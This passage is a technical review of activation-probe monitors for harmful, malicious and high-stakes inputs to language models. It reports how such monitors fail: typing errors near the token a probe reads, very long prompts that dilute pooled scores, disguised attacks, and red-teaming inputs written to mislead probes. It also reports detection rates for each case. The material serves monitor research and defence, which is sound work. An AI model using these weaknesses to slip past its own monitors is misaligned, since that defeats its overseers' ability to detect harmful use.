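The same probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest, where Wang and colleagues had found false alarm rates of 40% to 80%. The choice of harmful training data may explain the difference. AdvBench contains commands, so a probe trained on it should not learn to associate questions with harm. Despite the few false alarms on XSTest, people doing legitimate work on dangerous topics could not necessarily get an answer.

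Length may also have contributed to the blocking. The requests in the main set have 20 to 38 words, more than a typical AdvBench request. For each number in the activation, the probe takes the maximum over all tokens, which tends to rise with more tokens. Longer requests could therefore score differently regardless of their content, and the study does not isolate this effect.

### Correct ranking without a usable threshold

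In the table, the probe on Qwen-2.5-7B gave the harmful request the higher score in 93% of pairs, yet it blocked 81% of the legitimate requests. Both results are possible because the same threshold applies to every topic. Suppose a probe gives these scores to three pairs.

| Topic | Harmful request | Legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 9 | 7 |
| Fraud | 6 | 4 |
| Lock picking | 3 | 1 |

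The harmful request scores higher in every pair, so the pair ranking is perfect. But no single threshold separates the harmful requests from the legitimate ones. A threshold of 2 catches all three harmful requests but also blocks two legitimate ones, a threshold of 5 catches two and blocks one, and a threshold of 8 catches one and blocks none. AUROC compares each harmful request with every legitimate one, not just with its partner. The harmful request scores higher in six of the nine comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.67.

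In this example, harmful intent always adds 2 points to the score, but the topic can change it by 6. With a single threshold, the topic therefore affects the result more than the user's intent does. The probe still contains useful information about intent, and a developer who knew the topic could set a separate threshold for each topic.

Schwarz checked whether a better threshold would solve the problem for the real probes, choosing one on four fifths of the matched pairs, testing it on the rest, and repeating this until every pair had been tested. The average of the miss rate and the false-block rate was still 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

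Changing the type of probe mostly replaced wrongly blocked legitimate requests with missed harmful ones. Schwarz trained three other classifiers on the same AdvBench and Alpaca activations, including a small neural network, and set their thresholds the same way. These classifiers blocked only 0% to 21% of the legitimate requests in the main set but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

Schwarz uses the term "entanglement wall" for cases where a probe does very well on broad data, loses much of its ranking ability on matched pairs, and still makes many errors after its threshold is changed. Three of the five main probes met all the statistical criteria Schwarz set in advance. The evidence for the two Qwen models was mixed.

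The pairs are synthetic, in English and limited to single requests, so the blocking rates don't predict how many real users a probe would affect. One person assigned the labels. A language model that later checked them agreed 94% of the time, and leaving out the disputed pairs hardly changed the results. But the requests were not always well matched, because the same model rated the two requests in a pair as similar in form only 72% of the time.

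### What other training data can recover

Activations may still contain the necessary information despite this failure. When Schwarz trained new probes on the matched pairs, keeping both members of each test pair out of training, AUROC on the main set rose to 0.980 to 0.995 across the three models tested, and the average error fell to 4% to 11%. Probes trained on the 70 pairs also reached an AUROC of 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of pairs without further training.

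Text-only controls make both the failure and the recovery harder to interpret. Schwarz trained two classifiers on the words or letter sequences of the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts. Their AUROC fell from 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test to 0.535 and 0.567 on the matched pairs, barely better than guessing. Poor transfer is therefore not unique to activation probes, which kept more of their ranking ability than the text classifiers did.

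But text classifiers trained on the matched pairs also recovered, scoring 0.908 to 0.955 on the main set. The wording of the pairs must still contain strong clues, perhaps because the language model that wrote them tended to describe legitimate work in certain ways. Adding activations to the text features did not measurably improve performance. The high scores after matched training may therefore reflect regularities in the generated text as well as a real distinction between harmful and legitimate intent.

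Schwarz's matched probes needed little data, with each learning from about 56 pairs. Wu and Wei used many more examples for pairs of true and false statements that differ in a single phrase. To get halfway from guessing to each model's best score, one type of probe needed about 240 examples on a 72-billion-parameter model and about 8,200 on a model with half a billion parameters. Truth and harm are different tasks, but the comparison also suggests that Schwarz's pairs are easier to tell apart than their shared topics would imply.

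With a million labeled examples, the error (1 minus AUROC) on the true and false statements fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen-2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest. Errors on the matched harmful and harmless requests also fell steadily with model size. Probes can evidently learn from data with few word-level shortcuts. But the test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, so these results do not show that such probes transfer to other datasets.

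Some probes did better on the matched pairs without being trained on them. Schwarz also fitted probes to about 3,000 requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. The best method rescaled the activations to give less weight to directions along which requests vary regardless of harmfulness. In the three-pair example, this would shrink the differences between topics. The method ranked all 70 pairs correctly on all three models, with AUROCs from 0.945 to 0.974.

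With thresholds set on other requests from the same broad collection, these probes caught 94% to 97% of the harmful requests in the main set and blocked 16% to 26% of the legitimate ones. That is a large improvement, but the false-alarm rate is still high for a tool meant to block requests by itself. On the other three sets, they caught 81% to 91% of harmful requests and blocked 5% to 14% of legitimate ones. Schwarz chose this method after seeing how well it ranked the pairs, so the figures may be optimistic. The training data, the pooling rule and the method also changed together, so the study doesn't show which mattered most. More varied training data is a plausible candidate, since a probe trained on a broad set of synthetic conversations has transferred to real ones much better than the probes in Wang and colleagues' tests.

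## A probe trained on synthetic conversations and tested on real ones

A developer can keep a probe from learning the style of particular datasets by having one language model write all the training examples, positive and negative, in the same styles. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train a probe to detect high-stakes interactions, meaning those that might lead to significant harm. Although trained only on synthetic examples, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.916 over six outside test sets.

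The probe is meant to flag any high-stakes conversation, including those without harmful intent. A patient asking about chest pain and a criminal planning a fraud would both count, so an alarm is a reason to examine a conversation more closely, not to block it.

### Writing the training pairs

GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 examples in steps, because asking it directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages had produced results that relied too heavily on telltale words. It first described pairs of situations that shared a broad topic and a type of user. In one pair about the environment, a chemical plant was illegally dumping waste near a coastal town, and a school's composting project was losing volunteers.

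GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, with instructions to make the two messages as similar as possible. Both had the same language, tone, style and approximate length, but these varied from pair to pair. For example, the messages were in English, French, German or Hindi and ran from about 20 to 200 words. Because these features matched within each pair, they were of little use for predicting the label.

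The researchers then had GPT-4o rate each message's stakes from 1 to 10, and dropped messages rated 4 to 7 or rated with low confidence. They also trained a classifier based only on which words a message contains. It labeled 88.9% of the training data correctly, relying on words such as "crisis" and "safety" for high stakes and "minor" and "whiskers" for low stakes. The researchers removed the messages containing the words that best predicted the label.

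These pairs are matched much less closely than the pairs Schwarz used to test harm probes. A polluted coast and a school compost bin are both environmental topics, but a reader can guess from the subject alone which one is high-stakes.

### The test sets and their labels

Five of the six test sets contain text from real sources, and the sixth, ToolACE, is synthetic but comes from a different project. GPT-4o labeled all of them. The last column shows how often human raters agreed with its labels.

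| Test set | Contents | Examples | Average tokens | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chatbot conversations, including harmful requests | 2,984 | 276 | 89% |
| ToolACE | Conversations in which a model uses software tools | 734 | 804 | 87% |
| MT Samples | Doctors' medical reports | 604 | 785 | 93% |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 328 | 84% |
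| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 170 | 92% |
| Aya Redteaming | Multilingual prompts meant to elicit harmful output | 1,513 | 23 | 75% |

The study's main contributors rated a sample from every test set, with two raters per example. Overall, they agreed with GPT-4o 86.7% of the time but with each other only 77.6% of the time. This is roughly what we'd expect if GPT-4o's labels were correct and the raters made independent mistakes, since two people who are each right 86.7% of the time agree in 0.867² + 0.133², or 77%, of cases. Agreement was lowest on Aya Redteaming, where judgments often require cultural knowledge.

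The labels therefore seem reasonable, but GPT-4o also wrote and filtered the training data. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes. The test sets are also easier than real traffic because the researchers removed examples with middling ratings. An operator can't remove borderline conversations, where a monitor is most likely to make mistakes.

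### Probe types and detection rates

The researchers trained six types of probe, each with a different pooling rule, on layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. The best was an attention probe, which learns two directions, one for how much each token suggests high stakes and one for how much weight the token gets:

score = sum over tokens of (weight × stakes reading)

Suppose three tokens have stakes readings of 4, 0 and 0. A mean probe gives a score of 1.33, and a maximum probe gives 4. An attention probe that has learned to give the first token 80% of the weight gives 3.2. A softmax probe also takes a weighted average, but it uses the same direction to read each token's stakes and to set its weight.

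Attention, softmax and mean probes did best, with only small differences between them. Probes based on the maximum or on the last token did worse, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out synthetic data. It was 0.95 on HH-RLHF and 0.90 on Aya Redteaming, and averaged about 0.91 on the other four test sets. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught only about 43% of high-stakes examples on average, and detection was low on every test set except MT Samples.

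If the probe's scores for each class followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.916 would give a detection rate of about 35% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probe can't be used alone where false alarms directly affect users. They suggest using it as a first filter with a false-alarm rate of 20% to 40%, where it catches far more.

Labeling errors may also lower the measured detection rate. Suppose 5% of the examples labeled low-stakes are really high-stakes. A perfect probe would score these above all the true low-stakes examples, so a 1% limit on false alarms would let it flag only a fifth of them. If the mislabeled examples were typical high-stakes examples, the same threshold would catch only a fifth of the correctly labeled ones too, and the perfect probe's measured detection rate would be 20%. MTS Dialog has only 43 low-stakes conversations,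 so a 1% limit allows no false alarms, and one unusual conversation can determine the result.

### Comparison with language-model monitors

McKenzie and colleagues compared the probes with two kinds of language-model monitor. A prompted monitor is told to classify the conversation, and its score comes from the probabilities it gives to two fixed answers. A fine-tuned monitor is trained on the same synthetic examples as the probes. The table compares each monitor's average AUROC with the probes' and its compute per token with that of an attention probe, which uses about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token.

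| Monitor | AUROC compared with probes | Cost compared with probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1B models | Lower | 120,000 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | Lower | 1 million times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Higher | 1 million times |
| Gemma-3-12B, prompted or fine-tuned | Lower | 1.5 million times |
| Gemma-3-27B, prompted | Higher | 3.3 million times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | Higher | 8.5 million times |

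These savings apply only when Llama-3.3-70B is already answering the user. To monitor another model's conversations with this probe, an operator would have to run the first 31 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, which takes about as much compute as running all of Gemma-3-27B.

The ranking also depends on the measure. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the prompted Llama-3.1-8B caught more of the positives than the probes did, despite its lower AUROC, and the prompted Llama-3.3-70B caught the most, about 55%.

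Mental Health and Aya Redteaming are the fairest tests of transfer, because the researchers used samples from the other four sources during development, for example to choose prompts for the monitors. The probes outperformed every monitor except the prompted Llama-3.3-70B on Aya Redteaming, but did worse than nearly all of them on Mental Health, where false alarms included very short posts with no context, such as "What's the schedule?"

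### Adding a little target data

For the four sources with development samples, McKenzie and colleagues continued training the probe on a few labeled examples from the target setting. They report in their summary that 32 examples raised average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than any of the language-model monitors. Starting from the probe trained on synthetic data worked better than training on the target examples alone, even with 256 of them.

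This is a practical remedy for distribution shift, since a developer can label 32 conversations in an afternoon. But the comparison with the monitors is uneven because the researchers didn't fine-tune any monitors on the same target examples. GPT-4o also labeled those examples, so part of the gain may come from the probe matching GPT-4o's judgments on each source more closely. An operator can only collect target examples from a setting that already exists, so this doesn't help with the first conversations in a new one.

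### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

The researchers also tested a cascade. The probe scored every conversation, a language model checked those with scores closest to the median, and the system averaged the two scores for those conversations. Most combinations had a higher AUROC than either part alone. The exceptions were the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, which did best without the probe, and a prompted 1B model, which made the results much worse. A cascade that used the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 40% of conversations performed as well as that model did on all of them, with less than half the compute.

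Choosing conversations near the median works here because half of each test set is high-stakes, so the median falls between the two classes. If only 1% of real conversations were high-stakes, the median one would be clearly low-stakes, and the cascade would use its limited rechecks on ordinary chats. McKenzie and colleagues say they would not recommend this rule in deployment, where the probe would flag possible high-stakes cases for further analysis.

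### Re-tests in 2026

Three re-tests had mixed results. In a five-week project, Wiryadi (2026) translated the test sets into Indonesian, which was not in the training data. Average AUROC fell only from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama-3.1-8B, and by about as little on Gemma-3-12B. The gap between synthetic and natural text was much larger, at 6% to 13%.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained new probes on part of the original synthetic data, also using Llama-3.1-8B. Their attention probe scored 0.996 on held-out synthetic examples but only 0.755 on HH-RLHF, where their best probe reached 0.774. They suggest that the most plausible reason their result differs from the original is the smaller model.

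Model size probably explains only a small part of the gap. Bajwa and Poesio cite average scores from the original study of 0.887 for an 8B model and 0.916 for the 70B one, and Wiryadi also got a much better result than they did on the same 8B model. Wiryadi used layer 12, while Bajwa and Poesio used layer 20 and left out the formatting tokens that separate messages, which McKenzie and colleagues had included. Nobody has tested which of these choices matters, but a developer could apparently follow much of the published method and still get a far weaker probe.

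*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) reports the most detailed re-test. Four language models wrote new training examples, this time from prompts that described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. The table shows the average AUROC of probes on Gemma-3-27B.

| Test set | 80 training examples | 590 training examples |
|---|---|---|
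| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 0.937 | 0.969 |
| MT Samples | 0.974 | 0.980 |
| MTS Dialog | 0.959 | 0.964 |
| ToolACE | 0.798 | 0.820 |

The original result therefore does not depend on GPT-4o's writing or on thousands of examples. When the prompts gave only a general definition of high stakes, the averages over the four test sets were lower, at 0.84 to 0.90 with 590 examples. That range is the better estimate for a developer who doesn't know what users will send, but even it may be slightly optimistic, because Checkervarty used separate samples from the test sources to decide when to stop training.

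ToolACE was the hardest set in this re-test. McKenzie and colleagues had also noticed many missed cases there and explained that the stakes can depend on how a company uses the model. For example, looking up a stock price is routine in a casual chat but high-stakes in a system that supplies live trading data.

### Why this probe transferred

Using one source for both classes probably explains the result better than word filtering does, because it removes the dataset shortcuts that misled many harm probes. Checkervarty found that filtering generated examples by their wording had no effect. The original probe also did far better on the test sets than a classifier that used only word statistics, so it had learned more than vocabulary.

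The concept of high stakes also seems unusually easy to transfer. Checkervarty trained probes on real conversations of one kind and tested them on other kinds. The median AUROC was 0.87 for high stakes, 0.75 for harmful replies and 0.59 for whether a reply followed the user's instructions. Examples of high-stakes medical conversations apparently help a probe recognize high-stakes conversations in general, but seeing one way to ignore an instruction doesn't help it much in recognizing others.

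Part of this difference may come from topic. Three of Checkervarty's four test sets for harmful replies pair the same prompt with a harmful and a harmless reply, so the topic can't help a probe. The high-stakes test sets have no such control, and topics such as surgery or fraud are good evidence of high stakes. Relying on topic can therefore make a high-stakes probe more accurate, even though it makes a harm probe block legitimate work. The high-stakes probe does transfer well, but this doesn't show that a probe trained the same way could tell a malware analyst from an attacker. Testing the high-stakes probe on matched pairs, such as a routine and an urgent question about the same surgery, would show how much it relies on topic.

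The six test sets contain no inputs designed to defeat the probe, but McKenzie and colleagues also wrote about 100 difficult examples by hand. The probe flagged a harmless question about carrying a food delivery through an emergency exit and stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency", so some dependence on single words had survived the filtering. Blandfort and Graham (2025) retrained the probe in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*. Their version matched the original's average AUROC but often failed on inputs that a language model had written to mislead it.

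## How typing errors disturb probes, and how to reduce the damage

Typing errors change only the form of a text, whereas new datasets and topics also change its meaning, which makes it hard to tell which change caused a probe to fail. When a user misspells France as "Crance" and asks for its capital, Llama-3.1-8B still answers "Paris". *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured how such errors affect activations and the probes that use them to detect malicious messages. A few ordinary errors per message made one probe miss more than five times as many malicious messages. Applying the probe slightly later in the text removed most of this loss, at least on familiar datasets.

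All three authors work at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. Zenity Labs' blog post about the work, *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, describes the type of probe they tested as the baseline the company deploys.

The paper justifies the topic by stating that over 40% of real user inputs contain typing or grammar errors. That figure comes from *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-4 checked 500 messages users had sent to a chatbot. The count also includes messages with unrelated content, so the share with typing or grammar errors may be lower.

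### How far a typo turns an activation

David and colleagues took 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words and replaced single letters with letters from neighboring keys. They compared the activation at the mistyped token with the activation at the same place in the original prompt. Across four layers in each of three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B), the activation's direction changed by 43 to 56 degrees on average, while its length stayed about the same.

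For comparison, the activations at the end of two unrelated prompts differed by 34.6 degrees on average. Zenity Labs concludes that a typo moves a prompt's representation further than a change of meaning does. But it measured the 34.6 degrees at the marker that ends the user's message, which is the same token in every prompt, and measured the typo's angle where the token itself had changed. A different, correctly spelled word there might turn the activation just as far, and Zenity Labs doesn't report testing this.

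The disturbance fades quickly. In Llama, the turn ten tokens after the typo was less than 15% of its original size at all four layers. The pattern was similar in the other two models. One likely reason is that each later activation combines a correctly typed token with information from many earlier ones, so a single disturbed token has little influence.

Models also seem to repair typos internally. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for units that respond strongly to misspelled words. They gave the small model Gemma 2 2B definitions containing one typo and asked it to name the word defined. Switching off the 0.5% of units that responded most to typos lowered accuracy from 86% to 73%, while switching off random units made almost no difference. Switching off the typo-responsive units also lowered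 accuracy on correctly typed definitions, from 100% to 84%, so these units do more than repair typos.

Because the effect fades, an error matters most when it is close to the token a probe reads. A mistyped letter ten tokens before the end of the message rotated the final activation by 4.7 degrees. Ending a question with a period instead of a question mark rotated it by 7.9 degrees, and an out-of-place symbol at the end rotated it by 26.4. Errors also add up, and two typos 15 to 25 tokens apart left nearly twice the disturbance of one. Typos can have a larger effect in a short message, where every word is close to the end. In one such message, the typo in "Crance" rotated the final activation by 44.2 degrees.

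### From angles to probe scores

If two activations have the same length R and the angle between them is θ, the distance between them is

distance = 2R sin(θ/2)

The two activations form two equal sides of a triangle, and the distance between them is the third side. Splitting the triangle down the middle gives two right triangles, each contributing R sin(θ/2) to the third side, so the distance is 2R sin(θ/2).

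| Angle | Cosine similarity | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.985 | 0.17R |
| 30° | 0.866 | 0.52R |
| 50° | 0.643 | 0.85R |

This distance limits how much a linear probe's score can change. The score is w·x + b, so when a typo changes the activation from x to x′, the constant b cancels out and the score changes by w·(x′ − x). A dot product can't be larger than the product of the two lengths, so

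largest possible change in score = length of w × 2R sin(θ/2)

Suppose a probe's weights have length 1 and the activation has length 10. Rotating the activation by 10 degrees can then change the score by at most 1.7, and rotating it by 50 degrees can change it by at most 8.5. David and colleagues report angles because cosine similarity makes such differences look small. Going from 10 to 30 degrees triples the possible change in score but lowers the cosine only from 0.985 to 0.866.

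The actual change is usually much smaller than the limit, because only movement along w affects the score. In the 50-degree example, movement in a random direction would typically change the score by only about 0.13. The angles therefore show only that typos could disturb a probe.

### What typos did to detection

David and colleagues trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B with 168,440 messages from 29 datasets. About a third were malicious, including jailbreaks, prompt injections, harmful requests and scams. The probe read the last layer's activation at the end of the user's message. They trained it only on the original text and took the test messages from the same datasets.

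The researchers then added an average of 3.3 small errors to each test message, mostly near the end. These were mistyped letters, misplaced capitals and changes to the final punctuation.

| Test messages | AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.998 | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| With errors | 0.993 | 85.4% | 96.7% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe missed about 15 of every 100 malicious messages, up from 3. The AUROC hardly changed.

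Moving the threshold does not solve the problem. The 85.4% was already measured with the threshold reset so that 1% of the harmless messages with errors trigger an alarm. Typos barely moved most scores but moved a few a lot, so lowering the threshold cannot restore the original performance as it could if every score had dropped by the same amount. The median malicious score stayed about the same, but 5% of malicious messages lost at least 0.49 on the probe's scale from 0 to 1, while 5% of harmless messages gained at least 0.185. A threshold low enough to catch the malicious messages whose scores fell would therefore flag many more harmless ones. Even with five times as many false alarms, the probe caught slightly fewer malicious messages than it had before the errors.

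Typing errors affected the models much less than the probes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared 594 pairs of replies from three models, with one reply in each pair to an original prompt and the other to a version with errors. It judged that the model had understood the request the same way in 94.6% of pairs. With the same few errors as in the probe test, 82% to 96% of the replies were equivalent in substance, depending on the model and prompt type. A probe can therefore miss a malicious message that the model still understands.

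In a harsher test with an error in every second word, only 50% to 76% of replies were equivalent. Across both tests, 15 of 294 pairs of replies to malicious prompts changed from refusal to compliance, mostly in the harsher test, while 12 changed from compliance to refusal. Because the two counts are so close, the results are weak evidence for Zenity Labs' claim that typos weaken a model's refusals.

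Typos also did much less damage than a change of dataset. In a leave-one-dataset-out test on the seven datasets with both kinds of message, the probe caught only 38.9% of malicious messages without typos, at a 1% false-alarm rate. Adding typos lowered this to 35.4%. The average loss is small partly because the probe already missed almost all malicious messages in some datasets. On the two datasets where it still worked well, detection fell by 8 and 11 percentage points, close to the 12 points lost on familiar data.

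### Errors near the end and errors throughout

A small neural network is a more powerful classifier than a linear probe, but it lost about as much detection (12.5 percentage points) when it read the same token at the end of the message. Probes that pool readings from several tokens lost much less. The table shows how many percentage points of detection each probe lost at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Probe | A few errors, mostly near the end | An error in every second word |
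|---|---|---|
| Linear, end of message only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, average of all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention, all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Maximum-based, all tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

When typing errors disturb only a few tokens, pooling lets the other tokens outweigh them. With an error in every second word, too many tokens are disturbed for averaging to work. David and colleagues explain that attention and maximum-based probes can still rely on the less disturbed tokens. But averaging can't be the only reason the neural network did so badly, because the linear probe that averaged 16 tokens lost only 4.5 points. The neural network transforms each token's activation before averaging, which may have amplified the disturbances.

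The performance of the probe that read only the end of the message fell more with three typing errors than with dozens. This is probably because the three-error test changed the final punctuation, right next to where the probe reads, while the test with dozens of errors changed only letters within words.

Few users mistype half their words, so the right-hand column is a stress test. For ordinary errors, any of the pooled probes would be good enough. A developer worried about deliberate misspelling would have more reason to choose attention or maximum-based pooling, although neither test included an adaptive attack.

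### Reading the probe after a suffix

If the disturbance fades within about ten tokens, a probe could read the model's activations after it has faded. The message ends before that point, so David and colleagues add tokens after the message to give the probe later activations to read.

While a model processes a message, it stores intermediate results for each token in a cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again when it writes the reply. The repair uses a temporary copy of this cache:

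1. The model processes the user's message as usual.
2. The monitoring program appends a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens to the temporary copy.
3. The probe reads the activation at the last token of the suffix.
4. The program discards the copy, and the model writes its reply from the original cache.

The suffix therefore can't affect the reply. In these experiments, it was an instruction to reflect on the message and give a complete answer, with no mention of harm. The researchers put it in a separate system message, which left about half as much disturbance as putting it in the user's message. They also retrained the probe to read at the new position.

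The alternative was to keep the reading position and train the probe on messages with errors. Each training message received a random combination of one to four errors. The table shows detection at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Method | Original messages | Messages with errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of message | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 points |
| End of message, trained with errors | 97.5% | 93.8% | 3.7 points |
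| After the suffix | 99.3% | 98.7% | 0.6 points |

Training with typing errors recovered about 70% of the loss and adds no overhead when the probe is in use, but the developer has to anticipate which errors users will make. Even for individual error types included in training, detection ranged from 93.8% to 98.0%. The suffix doesn't require the developer to anticipate errors, and it reduced the loss by 95%. David and colleagues did not combine the two methods.

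Fading can't fully explain the improvement, because the suffix also helped on messages without errors. The extra tokens may give the model more opportunity to collect information from the whole message in one place.

The suffix did not make the probe less sensitive to typos on unfamiliar datasets, so the 95% reduction applies only to familiar ones. On the seven held-out datasets, typing errors lowered detection by 4.5 percentage points with the suffix and by 3.5 without it. The probe still caught more malicious messages with the suffix, whether or not they contained errors, and detection on the original messages rose from 38.9% to 47.2%. The reported tests of the suffix cover only a few errors near the end of a message, so they don't show whether it helps when errors occur throughout.

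The suffix adds little processing time or memory use. It added less than 4 milliseconds when messages were processed one at a time. When 32 messages were processed together, it added 71 to 135 milliseconds, an increase of about 35% for very short messages but only 3% for messages of about 1,500 tokens. It also used 3.75 megabytes of extra memory per request.

### Can typos destroy the information?

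These repairs can work only if the information a probe needs is still in the activations. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found signs in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* that it sometimes isn't. They trained probes on the activations of ten models to separate true statements from false ones, then altered the statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order and translation. Unlike David and colleagues, they retrained the probes on each altered version, so a mismatch between training and test text can't explain the results.

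On a set of simple statements, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, which fell steadily as typos and stray punctuation made the text more unusual. The probes read only the last token of each statement, so a later reading point might have helped. The researchers also asked the model directly whether each statement was true, which let it process the whole statement before answering. This method lost accuracy even faster than the probes did, which suggests that the errors damaged the model's access to the facts, not just the signal at one token.

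Typos may obscure malicious intent less than they obscure factual statements. A single wrong letter can obscure the name a factual statement depends on, while a malicious message usually contains several clues to its intent. The high detection rates after the suffix support this, at least for messages with few errors.

### Asking the model to classify the message

Since the suffix affects only the probe, it can also be a question to the model. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, had already tried this at OpenAI with a version of GPT-4o. After each passage, they added a question, such as whether it contained violence, and read a probe at the last token before the answer. They trained probes on English text and tested them on other languages. They also trained probes on single messages and tested them on conversations,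 and vice versa. In all four comparisons, the probes with a question did at least as well on the unfamiliar text as those without one. They suggest that the question makes the model gather the relevant information at the last token.

To find out which part of the question matters, David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, wrote a series of suffixes, each adding one element, and tested them on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. They used 13 benchmarks, nine of which contain malicious messages, and kept each test dataset out of training. To make the results comparable, they ranked every dataset's malicious messages against the same pool of harmless ones. The table shows the average change in AUROC compared with no suffix, in points of 0.01.

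| Content of the suffix | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Instruction to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Instruction to make a decision | +2.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Classify by grammar | +2.0 | +0.9 | +2.3 |
| Classify by length | −1.6 | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Classify as "A" or "B", undefined | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

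On Llama and Gemma, asking for a classification into two meaningless categories helped almost as much as naming malicious intent. David and Fomin conclude that the ranking improves because of the request to classify rather than the concept named in it. The largest gains came on datasets where the probe had been weak. On Llama, for example, naming malicious intent raised the AUROC on HarmBench from 0.809 to 0.911. Qwen gained little, perhaps because its average AUROC was already about 0.94.

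Some of the results don't support such a general conclusion. Classifying by length made the Llama probe worse than using no suffix, although classifying by grammar helped. On Gemma, even an unrelated fact about the ocean improved the score, so part of the gain came from reading the probe later. With only nine datasets, the differences between suffixes are uncertain.

The choice of category matters much more at a strict threshold. These are the average detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate, calculated from the results for the nine datasets.

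| Suffix | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 30% | 18% |
| Classify as "A" or "B" | 22% | 34% | 35% |
| Classify as malicious or benign | 51% | 35% | 42% |

On Llama, the meaningless categories lowered detection by 8 points, while naming malicious intent raised it by 20 points. David and Fomin therefore advise developers to name the real categories. Even then, the best probe missed about half of the malicious messages from unfamiliar datasets.

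A neutral suffix also gave inconsistent results across the two papers. In *Latent Undertow*, telling Llama to reflect on the message raised detection on unfamiliar datasets by 8 points. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, a very similar instruction lowered it by 9 points on the same model and layer. The papers used different datasets and set the threshold with different harmless messages, and either difference could be responsible. The effect also varied between datasets. The same instruction raised the Llama probe's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.89 on one set of prompt injections but lowered it from 0.83 to 0.63 on attempts to extract a password.

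### Why a suffix might help on unfamiliar attacks

David and Fomin compared the directions that separate malicious messages from harmless ones across attack datasets. On Gemma without a suffix, these directions were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. Adding a classification suffix raised the average to 0.90. With the suffix, a direction calculated from the other datasets separated a held-out dataset's attacks from harmless messages with an AUROC of about 0.93, up from 0.74. This could explain why the suffix made a probe trained on some attacks better at detecting others.

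However, any suffix raised the AUROC on Gemma to about 0.93, so the improvement doesn't depend on asking for a classification. It also doesn't explain why Llama had the largest gain in the main test, since Llama's directions already transferred with an AUROC of 0.93 without a suffix.

Suffixes also helped probes that pool readings from many tokens. David and Fomin tested five suffixes with four types of pooling on two layers of each model, and 110 of the 120 combinations had a higher AUROC than the same probe without a suffix. This count includes suffixes that don't ask for classification. In the main layers of Llama and Gemma, the unrelated fact gave at least 70% of the average gain from the meaningless categories, so most of the benefit for pooled probes seems to come from adding text at all. The best suffix varied with the type of pooling.

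Both Zenity papers leave gaps that matter for deployment. *Latent Undertow* tested probes on only one model and did not base its mix of errors on measurements of real typing. *Prompted to Discriminate* tested three models, but only on chat-style messages, not on requests in tables or the output of software tools. Tillman and Mossing's experiments, done outside Zenity, provide some support for asking a question before reading a probe, but they did not use the temporary cache or test meaningless categories.

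## Very long prompts and the probes built for Gemini

A very long prompt can cause a probe to miss harmful content even if the activations at the harmful words are unchanged, because the pooling rule combines them with hundreds of thousands of harmless ones. Google's Gemini models accept about a million tokens, enough for several software projects. Kramár and colleagues found that a standard linear probe for Gemini caught 86% of attacks in short prompts but fewer than 1% in long ones. A different pooling rule raised the rate for long prompts to 97%, but it did little against attacks written to look like something else.

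### Short prompts for training, long ones for testing

The probes use activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They monitor what the user sends, not the model's replies. Cybersecurity is hard to monitor because harmful and legitimate requests share much of their vocabulary, as in Schwarz's matched pairs.

The researchers excluded some kinds of prompts from training and even more kinds from validation, the step where they chose each probe's threshold.

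| Kind of prompt | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short harmless questions about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless conversations about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long harmless coding prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
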